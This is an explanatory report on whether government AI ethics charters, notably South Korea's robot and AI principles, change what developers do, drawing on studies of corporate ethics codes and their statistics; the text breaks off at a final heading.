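# Do government AI ethics charters change what developers do?

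## What is an AI ethics charter, and what counts as a change in behaviour?

An AI ethics charter is a document in which a government states ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) or robots, usually without legal force. South Korea began drafting one for robots in 2007, and many governments have followed. Most charters call for systems that are fair, safe and transparent, and most set no penalty for ignoring these principles. Governments write them partly to guide the people who build AI systems, but almost nobody has directly tested whether those people then build anything differently. The answer depends on what a charter is, how it could reach the person writing the software, and what would count as evidence that it had.

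### From a charter to a decision

Suppose a programmer at a recruitment company in Sydney has built a model that ranks job applicants. In a test on 100 men and 100 women, the model shortlists 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The company has promised the product to a client by Friday. The programmer can ship the model, or hold it back and look for the cause of the gap.

The Australian Government's voluntary charter, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), is relevant to this choice. Under its fairness principle, AI systems "should not involve or result in unfair discrimination". The charter can change the choice only if a programmer knows of it, thinks it applies to this model, intends to follow it, has the time and authority to do so, and then acts.

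More developers now know about AI ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, but in later studies far more of them had. Government documents contributed to some of this change, since the review includes work in which the Australian principles shaped what Australian practitioners knew. Elsewhere, the source was usually company policy, as in the United States and Britain, or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as in much of Europe.

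Deciding whether the charter applies is harder, because "unfair" can mean different things. The Australian Government's *5. Fairness* acknowledges that definitions of fairness differ and sometimes conflict. It distinguishes group fairness (similar outcomes across demographic groups) from individual fairness (treating individuals similarly). The recruitment model fails a group test, 40 against 30, but could still pass an individual one. If it gives the same score to any two applicants with the same record, and the men in the test happen to have more years of experience, the programmer can honestly conclude that nothing unfair has happened. Two programmers who both respect the charter could therefore make opposite decisions. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 prominent sets of guidelines, 17 of which cover fairness, and argued that engineers can hardly derive concrete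 technical choices from such abstract principles.

Some developers never consider the definition. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI ("RAI") procedures. Many data scientists thought it was irrelevant to their own projects. One skipped the fairness section of a system design template and completed only the part on data sources that she needed for her immediate task.

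*The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, by Kaptein and Schwartz, repeats an old objection from the philosopher John Ladd that the people who most need a code will ignore it, and good people already know what they ought to do. If he is right, a charter cannot change anyone's intentions. But his argument assumes that everybody belongs to one of those two groups. A well-meaning programmer may not realise that a gap of 40 to 30 is a reason to stop. Another may realise it but want an official document to show to a manager. A charter could influence people like these, however many there are.

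Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who did AI ethics work at technology companies, and found that even they lacked authority over products. They won changes mainly by presenting ethics as a regulatory or product quality issue. The organisations compared in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) had visible ethics functions, but these had little power to alter decisions once the organisations were under competitive pressure to deploy quickly. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give this work low priority. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people who have their own reasons to feel short of resources, but they broadly agree.

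Finally, the programmer may act and get it wrong. Given an extra week, they might make the obvious fix and delete the column that records each applicant's sex, as participants in one of the reviewed studies did. This often fails because other columns, such as career breaks, carry some of the same information, so the gap can remain.

If 80% of the programmers who reach each of the five steps pass it, about 33% complete all five (0.8⁵). If half pass each step, about 3% do. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how many programmers can know about a charter while few change what they do. The charter's effect is the difference between what a programmer does and what the same programmer would have done without it. Even 33% is therefore too high, since some of those programmers would have held the model back anyway. Australia, for example, already has laws against discrimination, which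 the fairness principle refers to.

### Charters, codes, soft law and law

A charter comes from a government, while a code of ethics is a written set of standards that a company or professional body sets for its own members. Kaptein and Schwartz place company codes below professional, industry and national codes, and place international codes above them all.

An employer can train, promote or dismiss the people its code covers, and a professional body can expel its members. A government that only publishes a charter has no such power over programmers. Charters may therefore have less effect than corporate codes, for which research has found mixed results. But they could have more, because companies know that a government can follow a charter with a law.

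Both kinds of document are forms of soft law. *Soft law 2.0*, by researchers at Arizona State University, defines soft law as programmes that set substantive expectations which governments cannot directly enforce. The researchers counted 634 such programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, about a third of them started by governments. About two-thirds of the 634 had no public mechanism for ensuring that their expectations were met, according to a member of the same team in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*.

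Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that a court or regulator can enforce. Much of what governments have written about AI is not hard law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) in places such as Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union, and found that only 22% were in binding law.

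It also matters whether a government is addressing private developers (the individuals who design, build or test AI systems), companies, or its own agencies. The Australian Government wrote its principles for businesses and governments. Individual developers would therefore encounter them mostly through their employers, although the accountability principle does concern the individuals responsible for each phase of a system's life. A company can turn a principle into a rule for releasing its systems. A government has more direct influence over its own agencies because it can give them orders. Brazil, for example, has a binding resolution on how its courts may adopt AI. Governments often choose this easier target. Among the provisions on assessing large-scale risks that Schwab and colleagues found, 46% placed the duty on a public authority. An agency's compliance with a charter is therefore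 weak evidence that a private company will comply.

### A ladder of evidence

Researchers have measured the influence of codes and charters in very different ways. It helps to order these measures by how close they come to capturing the effect on people, which is what ultimately matters.

| Rung | What the researcher records | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether developers know of the charter | The programmer has heard of the fairness principle |
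| Stated intention | What developers say they would do in a described situation | The programmer tells a survey, "I would hold back a biased model" |
| Self-reported practice | What developers say they have done | The programmer reports that the team tests for bias |
| Documented practice | What files, policies and templates contain | The project folder holds a completed fairness checklist |
| Observed conduct | What someone other than the developer sees | An auditor confirms that the team ran the test and delayed the release |
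| Harm | What happens to the people affected | Fewer qualified women miss out on interviews |

A good result at one level does not establish a good result at the next. People can be aware of a charter and still be indifferent to it, as the data scientists who skipped the paperwork showed. Studies usually measure stated intentions with vignettes, which briefly describe a dilemma and ask respondents what they would do. Respondents face no real client or deadline, and they can give the answer that reflects well on them without facing any consequences. They may also picture the situation differently from one another, so the same answer can reflect different judgements.

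Self-reports have a similar weakness. Of the 79 empirical studies of company codes that Kaptein and Schwartz examined, 61% measured people's perceptions of practice, and only four used more or less objective data, such as the number of civil actions against a company. Questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. The choice of measure can therefore make a code look more or less effective than it is.

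It is easy to check whether a document such as a checklist exists, but its existence doesn't prove that developers changed their behaviour. One team that Nahar and colleagues studied filled in its assessment templates after the work was over, solely to show clients that it had complied. An auditor checking only the documents would have recorded good practice. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible form of a rule while leaving daily practice unchanged.

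Real changes in conduct can also fail to reduce harm, as with the deleted column. Harm is also difficult to count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise may reflect more careless developers, more people using AI, or more people reporting failures.

A charter can change behaviour without passing through every rung of the ladder. A programmer who has never heard of the charter may work through a release checklist that a company lawyer copied from it. A survey of awareness would miss that effect, but someone observing the programmer's work would catch it. For AI, though, most of the evidence is on the lower rungs. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments.

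### Reading the numbers

A control group consists of people who do not receive what is being tested but are otherwise like those who do, ideally because the researcher assigned everyone at random. In a 1979 experiment by Hegarty and Sims, 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Some had a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour. The control group had a letter from the president that did not mention ethics, so the researchers could separate the effect of the message from the effect of getting a letter. For example, if 30 of 100 programmers who read a charter ship a biased model, and 40 of 100 in the control group do, the charter's estimated effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points.

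A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For those two groups of 100, the 95% interval runs from 23 points fewer biased releases to 3 points more, so the charter may have done nothing. With the same percentages and 1,000 people in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14 points fewer. When researchers report "no significant difference", they usually mean that the interval includes zero, which can easily happen in a small study even when there is a real effect.

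The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. If readers of an ethics code average 53 on a test of ethical judgement, non-readers average 50 and the standard deviation is 15, then d is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average reader outscores about 58% of non-readers.

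A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If hours of ethics training and recorded violations have a correlation of −0.3, differences in training account for 9% of the variation in violations (0.3 squared). The correlation doesn't show whether training prevents violations or careful companies buy more training. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

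A meta-analysis pools many studies of the same question and gives more weight to the more precise ones, usually the larger ones. If a study of 100 people finds an effect of 10 points and a study of 400 finds 2 points, weighting by size gives 3.6. Pooling reduces the error from small samples, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the studies share. If fifty studies measure only what developers say they intend to do, pooling them gives a precise estimate of stated intentions but doesn't show whether behaviour changed.

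### Why countries make poor control groups

Comparing developers in countries with and without a charter is not a reliable test of whether charters change behaviour, because governments do not adopt them at random. The Arizona State researchers found that soft law on AI was concentrated in high-income economies, and that about 54% of the programmes came from the United States, Europe or international organisations. Rich countries also tend to have more AI companies and more journalists and regulators looking for failures, so a country with a charter could easily record more harm than a country without one.

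Causation can also run from behaviour to charter. Kaptein and Schwartz make this point about companies, which have more reason to write a code when they face legal action. Similarly, a government may publish a charter because a scandal has just embarrassed it, or because its industry already favours the principles. Other influences also act on developers at the same time. A German developer who tests for bias may be responding to the GDPR, company policy or the country's tradition of works councils, and a comparison of countries cannot separate the effects of these from those of a charter.

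A charter can also influence developers outside the country that issued it. A programmer in a country without a charter can read another government's, and a multinational may apply one internal policy everywhere. Most of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied are trying to influence models that foreign companies build, so the conduct their charters might change takes place abroad.

Comparing one country before and after its charter removes some of these problems but adds another, because attitudes have shifted everywhere. When a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, the practitioners described a broad move towards taking AI ethics seriously. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that whole change would look like the effect of any charter adopted in those years.

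A better design combines the two comparisons. Suppose the share of companies testing for bias rises from 20% to 35% in a country that adopts a charter, and from 18% to 30% over the same years in one that does not. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points minus 12, or 3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the share would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the charter, but the industry in the country that adopted one may well have already been changing faster.

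## What did governments write, and what became of it?

South Korea is the best single-country case because its government drafted a charter for robots in 2007 and published ethical principles covering AI in 2018, 2020 and 2026, and the country has had a binding AI law since January 2026. One country's history can show what its government wrote, when, and what else was happening, but it cannot isolate a charter's effect.

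### A robot charter that stayed a draft

In March 2007 the South Korean Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy said it would write a Robot Ethics Charter. The motive was partly commercial. *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (Journal of Korean Electronics, 2007) reported that the government wanted Korean companies to hold 15% of the world robot market by 2013 and expected household robots to lead the way. Families would first have to accept the robots in their homes.

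Early reports differ on who was drafting South Korea's ethical code for robots. BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. By May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code* (2007) described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. Both the Korean trade journal and Reuters expected the group to borrow from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves.

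The plans officials described were more practical and mostly concerned people. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) listed ethical limits on development, ethics for users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. In August an official told AFP (2007) that the main aims were to keep humans in control, prevent illegal use, protect the data robots collect, and make every robot identifiable and traceable. Military robots would need separate rules, and South Korea had unveiled an armed sentry robot the year before. The official also stressed that the purpose was "not to restrict the development of robotics".

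The ministry first promised the charter by the end of 2007. In May, Reuters reported that it would appear online in early June and that the government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks. In August the drafters were still working on it.

Parliament then gave the charter a legal basis. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defines the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use intelligent robots. Under Article 18, the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter but does not have to. The next paragraph of the same article requires the government to prepare measures for spreading the charter.

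The Korean government never issued the charter. In *A Tough Balancing Act*, a history of Korean AI governance, Park, Cho and Lim (2024) found that it was still a draft with no formal plan for adoption. Some scholars had published a revised draft in 2018, when the Act was about to expire, but parliament extended the Act to June 2028 without the government adopting any text. The legal framework remains in the October 2025 version of the Act, which retains Article 18 (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025), and in the ministry's 2024 version of the implementing decree, which has one article on the charter's content and another on a robot ethics advisory committee.

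Park and colleagues suggest two reasons for the neglect. Most Korean robots worked in factories, where the public rarely encountered them. Sales of industrial robots came to about 2,975 billion won in 2022, against 982 billion won for service robots. Public attention also moved to AI, and questions about robots became part of that debate. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why officials missed their own deadline in the first year. Korean robot makers never had an official charter to follow, so their conduct since 2007 isn't evidence for or against charters in general.

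### Principles for AI, and a promise not to interfere

In March 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game go. Park and colleagues think the match was one of the main triggers of serious discussion about governing AI in Korea, although the public at first reacted mostly favourably. That December the government published a master plan for an "intelligent information society", which included an ethical framework among its tasks.

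In 2018, Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, jointly with a government agency and the Information Culture Forum, released the country's first official AI ethics principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency (PACT). The framework made developers, providers and users responsible for them. Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation now specifies the principles' content. But when a Korean regulator first acted against a company over a failure of AI governance, in 2021, it used the privacy law rather than the principles.

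The government published a fuller charter, the Human-centred AI Ethical Standards, on 23 December 2020. An expert group had analysed principles from Korea and abroad, written a draft and collected opinions on it for a year. The charter had three basic principles and ten requirements, covering the whole process of developing and using AI. It was mostly conventional, except that the government declared a preference for self-regulation. The government said that it was "avoiding constraints on both AI R&D and industrial growth" and did not want to burden companies pursuing legitimate profits.

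This weakened the threat of a law, since the government was telling companies that it would rather not pass one. Six bills on AI and related technologies had also lapsed in parliament that May. A follow-up strategy in May 2021 proposed ethics education for researchers, students and the public, a self-assessment checklist for developers, and a public forum. It offered help to companies that wanted to comply but included no checks on those that didn't.

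Large Korean companies wrote principles of their own. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, published an algorithm ethics charter in January 2018. Samsung Electronics followed in 2019, SK Telecom and the search company NAVER in 2021, and LG in 2022. SK Telecom also developed a checklist for every stage of a product's life, and NAVER published case studies of how it had applied its principles.

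Park and colleagues argue that similarities between these documents and the government's guidance underscore the government's influence, but similar wording is weak evidence of it. Kakao and Samsung published before the 2020 standards existed, and those standards followed international guidance, including the OECD's 2019 principles, which a Korean-chaired group drafted. A company and a ministry could share wording because both copied a third document. The government's influence may still well be real, because Korean officials also nudge companies through incentives and direct talks.

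### Lee Luda

In December 2020, the same month as the ethical standards, the Korean start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Within a month, hundreds of thousands of people were using it. The company had trained a language model on real private conversations. When a user wrote a message, the system searched a database of sentences written by women in their twenties and sent back one that fitted. Some of its replies were abusive or discriminatory towards women and other groups, and some revealed personal information. ScatterLab suspended the service and later scrapped the model.

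The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, opened an investigation in January 2021. It found that ScatterLab had collected messaging conversations and user IDs through its other services without proper consent and used them to build the chatbot. According to Choi in *Shaping AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop in Seoul, one source was a dating-advice service to which people had given their chat logs.

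ScatterLab's possible defence was an exception in the privacy law. Since 2020, companies had been allowed to process pseudonymised data, in which identifying details are replaced, for scientific research without consent. The regulator rejected this defence because ScatterLab had not done enough to disguise the people in the conversations, and because sending strangers whole sentences from those conversations through a chatbot was not scientific research. In April 2021 it ordered corrective measures and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000.

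ScatterLab changed its practice substantially. In early 2022 it announced ethics principles, a new privacy policy and rules for dealing with abusive conversations. It added a model to detect abuse and introduced penalties for abusive users. In its beta tests, 99.78% of the new chatbot's replies were reportedly non-toxic. Lee Luda 2.0, launched in October 2022, generated its own sentences instead of retrieving other people's. Park and colleagues note that this design was more likely to qualify for the research exception.

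ScatterLab collected its data and built its system before the government published the 2020 standards, so the scandal was not a fair test of them. The aftermath is better evidence, and it suggests that the privacy law mattered more than the charter. The regulator's objections concerned consent, disguising identities and reusing sentences, and the company's redesign directly addressed the last of these. But ScatterLab had also lost its product and been condemned in the press, and it might have changed without a fine. At the Seoul workshop, the researcher Yubeen Kwon credited technology, the market, regulators, users and ethical guidelines with making the chatbot acceptable again, but one case is not enough to rank them.

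Park and colleagues describe the scandal as a "clarion call" that made other companies re-examine their practices. NAVER published its principles in February 2021, weeks after the news broke, but it had developed them with Seoul National University and must have started earlier.

### A law with a light touch

Lee Luda also changed what legislators proposed. A bill from July 2021 would have required developers only to "endeavour" to make AI trustworthy, with no penalties for failing. Another, from that November, would have imposed specific obligations on developers of high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or border control. In 2023, a bill that merged several proposals drew objections from industry over its high-risk requirements and from civil society groups over its preference for allowing products first and regulating later.

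Parliament eventually passed a compromise, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Operators of high-impact systems must also manage risks and provide for human oversight. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to notify users, ignoring a corrective order or, if they are large foreign companies, failing to appoint a representative in Korea. That maximum is less than a third of what ScatterLab paid under the privacy law.

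The science ministry has also promised not to impose these fines for at least a year, so none is likely before late January 2027. Shim Jae-min's *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference Case for Global Regulation* (2026) reported in October that the Act's first year had put guidance ahead of punishment. The praise in the headline comes from Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in gentle enforcement. Edaily's *Half a Year of the AI Basic Act* (2026) reported in July that Korean companies were nevertheless concerned about the criteria for deciding which systems are high-impact. Yeo-kyung Chang of the Digital Justice Network, a Korean campaign group, made the opposite criticism at the Seoul workshop. She objected that the Act bans no uses outright, not even emotion recognition or biometric surveillance, and exempts AI for national defence and security.

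Article 27 of the Act provides for a new charter, which the government announced on 24 August 2026. The ministries' *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles* (2026) set out three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles. They replace the 2020 standards, which predated the spread of generative AI. According to mt.co.kr's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026), officials began the revision in December 2025 and collected 153 opinions from industry, civil society, academics and the public.

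The ministries describe the principles as a self-regulatory norm without legal force. But an annex gives more practical direction than many charters do, because it lists separate tasks for providers, users, and government and society. If the recruitment programmer worked in Seoul, they would read that providers should check data, algorithms and outputs for bias and take the steps needed to reduce it. That is a reason to investigate before release, but it doesn't settle whether the gap between men and women is unfair, since the ministries also state that bias cannot be removed entirely and that what counts as discrimination depends on context. The ministries decline to rank the principles when two or more conflict, and they warn against reading the annex as adding new duties.

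Experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) called the 2026 principles a broad declaration of values whose effect will depend on practice in each sector. The government plans checklists for individual sectors, worked examples and teaching materials. The principles' effect on developers can't be assessed until these materials exist and someone has observed developers using them.

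### What other governments wrote

In 2010, a workshop held by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and its Arts and Humanities Research Council produced five *Principles of Robotics*, published in 2011. Unlike Asimov's laws, which were rules for robots, the principles were written for the people who design, build and use them. The participants held that robots are tools and products, that humans are the responsible agents, and that it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. The engineering council funds much of Britain's robotics research and could have made the principles a condition of its grants, but it offered them as a contribution to debate. When academics returned to the principles in a 2017 journal issue, they argued mostly about whether the principles were right, for example whether robots are really only tools, and paid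 much less attention to whether roboticists had followed them.

Australia tested its charter with companies, which is more than most governments have done. After publishing eight principles in November 2019, the government recruited Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and a smaller company, Flamingo AI, to try them out, and published case studies. The five companies volunteered, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. They also chose which of their own systems to discuss and described their own conduct, and there was no comparison group of similar companies that didn't use the principles. The case studies can therefore show that a willing company finds the principles usable, but not how many companies are willing.

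Japan moved gradually from values towards instructions. A government council adopted seven *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in 2019, and in April 2024 two ministries merged several sets of guidance into the *AI Guidelines for Business*. These have separate parts for developers, providers and business users, and come with checklists. An AI law passed in 2025 lets the government investigate serious cases and give companies guidance or advice, but it has no fines.

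Singapore has done the most to turn principles into procedures. Its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019, revised in 2020) covers, among other things, who in a company is accountable for an AI system and how much a human should be involved in each decision. The authorities added a self-assessment guide and examples from companies in 2020, and in 2022 introduced AI Verify, software that companies can use to test their own models for properties such as fairness. Using any of this is voluntary, and the framework does not require companies to fix the gaps they find.

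In China, an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* in September 2021. It has six general norms and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The document sets no penalties, but the government soon imposed binding rules on some of the same subjects, covering recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media and generative AI in 2023. Chinese developers have worked under both the norms and binding law almost from the start, so the effect of the norms alone is very hard to identify.

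| Charter | Addressee | Main duties | Monitoring | Sanction | Training | Reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2007 (draft) | Developers, makers and users of robots | Human control, data protection, traceable robots | None announced | None | Planned for school textbooks | None announced |
| South Korea, 2020 | Everyone developing or using AI | Three principles, ten requirements | Self-assessment checklist proposed in 2021 | None | Proposed for researchers, students and the public | None |
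| South Korea, 2026 | Providers, users, government and society | Seven principles, with tasks for each group | Self-checklists planned | None | Teaching materials planned | Users should tell providers about faults |
| Britain, 2011 | Designers, builders and users of robots | Five principles, including legal responsibility | None | None | None | None |
| Australia, 2019 | Businesses and governments | Eight principles | Voluntary pilot | None | None | People affected should be able to challenge outcomes |
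| Japan, 2024 | Developers, providers and business users | Common principles, with tasks for each group | Company's own, with checklists | None | Staff education on AI | No protected channel |
| Singapore, 2020 | Companies that use AI | Accountability, human involvement, testing | Self-assessment; voluntary software tests | None | Staff training recommended | Customer feedback |
| China, 2021 | Managers, developers, suppliers and users | Six general and 18 specific norms | Self-review | None | Better ethical literacy is a general norm | Users should report flaws |

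The sanction column is the same in every row, but it understates the pressure on developers where other laws cover similar conduct. For example, a Korean developer who misuses personal data can be fined regardless of the ethics principles. The monitoring column varies more. Over time, governments have tended to add checklists and tests, but in every case the company assesses itself. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which government agencies sign, is unusual because outside reviewers have examined how the signatories apply it.

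The largest omission is in the last column. Several governments want customers or users to report problems, but none of these charters gives employees a protected way to do so. A user of the recruitment system sees only one rejection at a time, whereas the programmer saw the gap between men and women before anyone had applied. If a manager decides to ship the product anyway, the charters name nobody the programmer can tell.

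### How many documents have a mechanism

These eight are among the better-known charters, and governments have supplied tools for several of them. In a broader database from Arizona State University, only about 200 of the 634 programmes had a public mechanism for meeting their own expectations. The database also includes programmes by companies, professional bodies and others, so the proportion for government charters alone may differ.

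The database stops at the end of 2019, so it misses South Korea's 2020 and 2026 principles, China's norms and Singapore's later tools. The more recent review by Schwab and colleagues does not update it, because they examined whether provisions were legally binding, not whether anyone had a way of carrying them out. A non-binding charter can still have a checklist or an ethics committee behind it, and a binding law can go unenforced, as is currently the case with Korea's AI fines.

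Counting mechanisms also gives equal weight to very different things, such as a checklist that a company fills in privately and an inspection by an outsider. The researchers could record only what organisations had made public, so they would miss a ministry that nudges companies in direct talks, as Korean officials do, and would count a committee that never meets. South Korea's government never adopted its robot charter, although few charters have had more provisions on paper for carrying them out. The country's robot law provides for an advisory committee, five-yearly plans that must cover the charter's practice, and a duty to publicise the charter.

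## Do corporate codes of ethics reduce misconduct?

The best-known government charters carry no penalties, so researchers have little to compare. Companies differ much more in whether they have a code and whether they punish employees who break it, so researchers can test whether having or enforcing a code is associated with better conduct. They mostly study bribery, fraud, padded expenses and misleading customers, and few of the studies involve people who work with computers.

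### A tally of 79 studies

Of the 79 studies Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. Although about half the studies found some positive relationship, this does not mean that codes work about half the time.

But a tally like this counts a study of 50 people the same as one of 5,000, and it treats "no significant difference" as evidence that codes do nothing. Suppose every code improved conduct by 0.2 standard deviations. A study comparing 100 employees with a code to 100 without would find a significant result only about 29% of the time, and it would need nearly 400 people in each group to find one 80% of the time. Codes could therefore have a small effect and still produce much the same mixture of results.

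Surveys may overstate how well corporate codes of ethics work. Kaptein and Schwartz noticed that results were especially positive when respondents judged their own organisations' codes. In 1980, for example, the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation, found that 91% of managers were satisfied with their company's code, but a manager can be satisfied with a code without knowing whether it has reduced misconduct. Studies of students were more negative, perhaps because many of them tested decisions immediately after participants had read a code, which is very different from working under one for years.

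Later research has not settled whether codes reduce misconduct. Babri, Davidson and Helin (2021), in *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics*, reviewed 100 empirical papers published between mid-2005 and mid-2016. Most were still about what codes contain or the effects of having one, and fewer were about how people inside a company use them.

### Two meta-analyses

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) drew on 30 years of research to examine why people make unethical choices at work. It covered individuals ("apples"), the issues they face ("cases"), and their workplaces, including any code of ethics ("barrels"). Its main outcome, unethical choice, combined what people intended to do with what they did.

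In a pooled analysis of 19 samples with 10,414 people, the correlation between having a code of ethics and unethical choices was only 0.038 in size, and its interval included zero. The correlation for code enforcement, from seven samples with 6,092 people, was 0.479 in size, with far fewer unethical choices where companies enforced their codes.

Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, reached a more favourable conclusion about codes themselves. She narrowed 86,199 search results to 36 studies, all from before 2004. She kept studies of individuals' own conduct separate from studies in which employees described their company's conduct, because the two can have different causes.

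Among individuals, having a code was associated with more ethical judgements (d = 0.19), intentions (d = 0.28) and behaviour (d = 0.20, interval 0.09 to 0.31). People may find it easier to promise good conduct than to deliver it, which would explain the larger figure for intentions, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure the difference is real. Employees of companies with codes also reported better conduct by their companies (d = 0.17).

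Schell-Busey concluded that codes deserve the central role they have had in policy on corporate crime, but the evidence is weak for such a strong conclusion. About 87% of the studies relied on self-reports, and 73% did not assign people to groups at random. In most studies, respondents told the researcher whether their company had a code. In one typical study, people in companies with a code rated their own behaviour as more ethical than people in companies without one did. The code may have improved their behaviour or taught them which answers sound good, or ethical people may prefer to work for companies that have codes.

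The randomised studies avoid the last problem. In the three that measured judgements, a code had a much larger effect (0.49) than in the eight studies without random assignment (0.08). This is good evidence that showing people a code can change what they judge to be wrong, at least for a while.

The effect of codes on conduct is less clear. Three of the eight results on individual behaviour came from laboratory or "in-basket" exercises, in which participants play a manager working through memos, some of which offer a chance to do something wrong. The average effect was 0.11, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.32. In one of these exercises, which tested top executives and controllers (who oversee company accounts), having a code made no significant difference to the share who made a fraudulent decision. Schell-Busey ran many comparisons between types of study and warned that some of the differences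 could be due to chance.

Two other features of her sample matter for charters. About nine in ten of the studies were done in the United States, and she found no unpublished ones. The three American studies of intentions averaged 0.48, while the two from the Netherlands and Turkey averaged about zero. She suggested that American companies might have better codes because they had used them for longer, but five studies are too few to establish that. Unpublished studies are more likely to report that a code did nothing, and she calculated that eight missing studies with no effect would halve the figure for individual behaviour.

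Her results on enforcement depended on how researchers measured it. When they recorded only whether a company enforced its code, the effects were positive but not significant, at 0.18 for judgements (interval −0.07 to 0.42) and 0.38 for intentions (just below zero to 0.76). When employees rated on a scale how far they agreed that their company enforced its code, the correlation with the company's behaviour was 0.14, which was significant but came from only two studies.

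Schell-Busey thought the scale was probably the better measure, because companies enforce codes to different degrees and a yes-or-no measure doesn't record those differences. She also acknowledged that the results might differ because of how the data were collected. Most of the yes-or-no results came from experiments that randomly varied whether the company punished misconduct, whereas both results from the scale came from questionnaires. An employee who thinks badly of a company may report both weak enforcement and a lot of misconduct.

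### How far do the two disagree?

Kish-Gephart and colleagues reported correlations, while Schell-Busey mostly reported d, the standardized difference between group means. For groups of equal size, the correlation is d divided by the square root of (d² + 4), so her d of 0.20 for individual behaviour is equivalent to a correlation of 0.10.

The last column of the table restates the same correlations in terms of the recruitment model, for 200 hypothetical programmers. Half have a code (or strong enforcement), half don't, and 100 of the 200 ship the biased model.

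| Relationship | Correlation | Share of variation (correlation squared) | Programmers who ship the model, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code exists, unethical choice (Kish-Gephart and colleagues) | 0.038 | 0.1% | 52 without a code, 48 with one |
| Code exists, individual behaviour (Schell-Busey) | 0.10 | 1% | 55 without, 45 with |
| Enforcement on a scale, company behaviour (Schell-Busey) | 0.14 | 2% | 57 with weak enforcement, 43 with strong |
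| Enforcement, unethical choice (Kish-Gephart and colleagues) | 0.479 | 23% | 74 with weak enforcement, 26 with strong |

The two meta-analyses give similar estimates of the relationship between having a code and misconduct. Kish-Gephart and colleagues found a relationship of 0.04, which might be zero, and Schell-Busey found one of 0.10, which probably isn't. Schell-Busey's interval, converted in the same way, runs from about 0.04 to 0.15, so the lower estimate is at its edge. Their conclusions differ mostly because only one result was statistically significant. Pooling intentions with behaviour doesn't explain Kish-Gephart and colleagues' lower estimate, since codes did better on intentions than on behaviour in Schell-Busey's data.

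Even an effect that accounts for only 1% of the variation could mean ten fewer biased releases per 100 programmers, which would be a good return on a document that costs little to write. At the lower figure, there would be about four fewer. Neither figure shows that the code caused the reduction.

If the effect had been the same in all 19 samples, which totaled 10,414 people, the interval around 0.038 would have run from about 0.02 to 0.06. The actual interval included zero, which suggests that the samples differed by more than chance. Codes probably go with better conduct in some workplaces and not in others, though the average doesn't show this difference.

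Both studies found that stronger enforcement went with better conduct, but they disagree about the size of the relationship. A correlation of 0.479 is equivalent to a d of about 1.09, which is well above the top of both of Schell-Busey's intervals for yes-or-no measures and more than three times her result from the scale. The larger estimate shows only an association, and more experiments would be needed to show that enforcement causes the improvement.

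### When managers ignore the code

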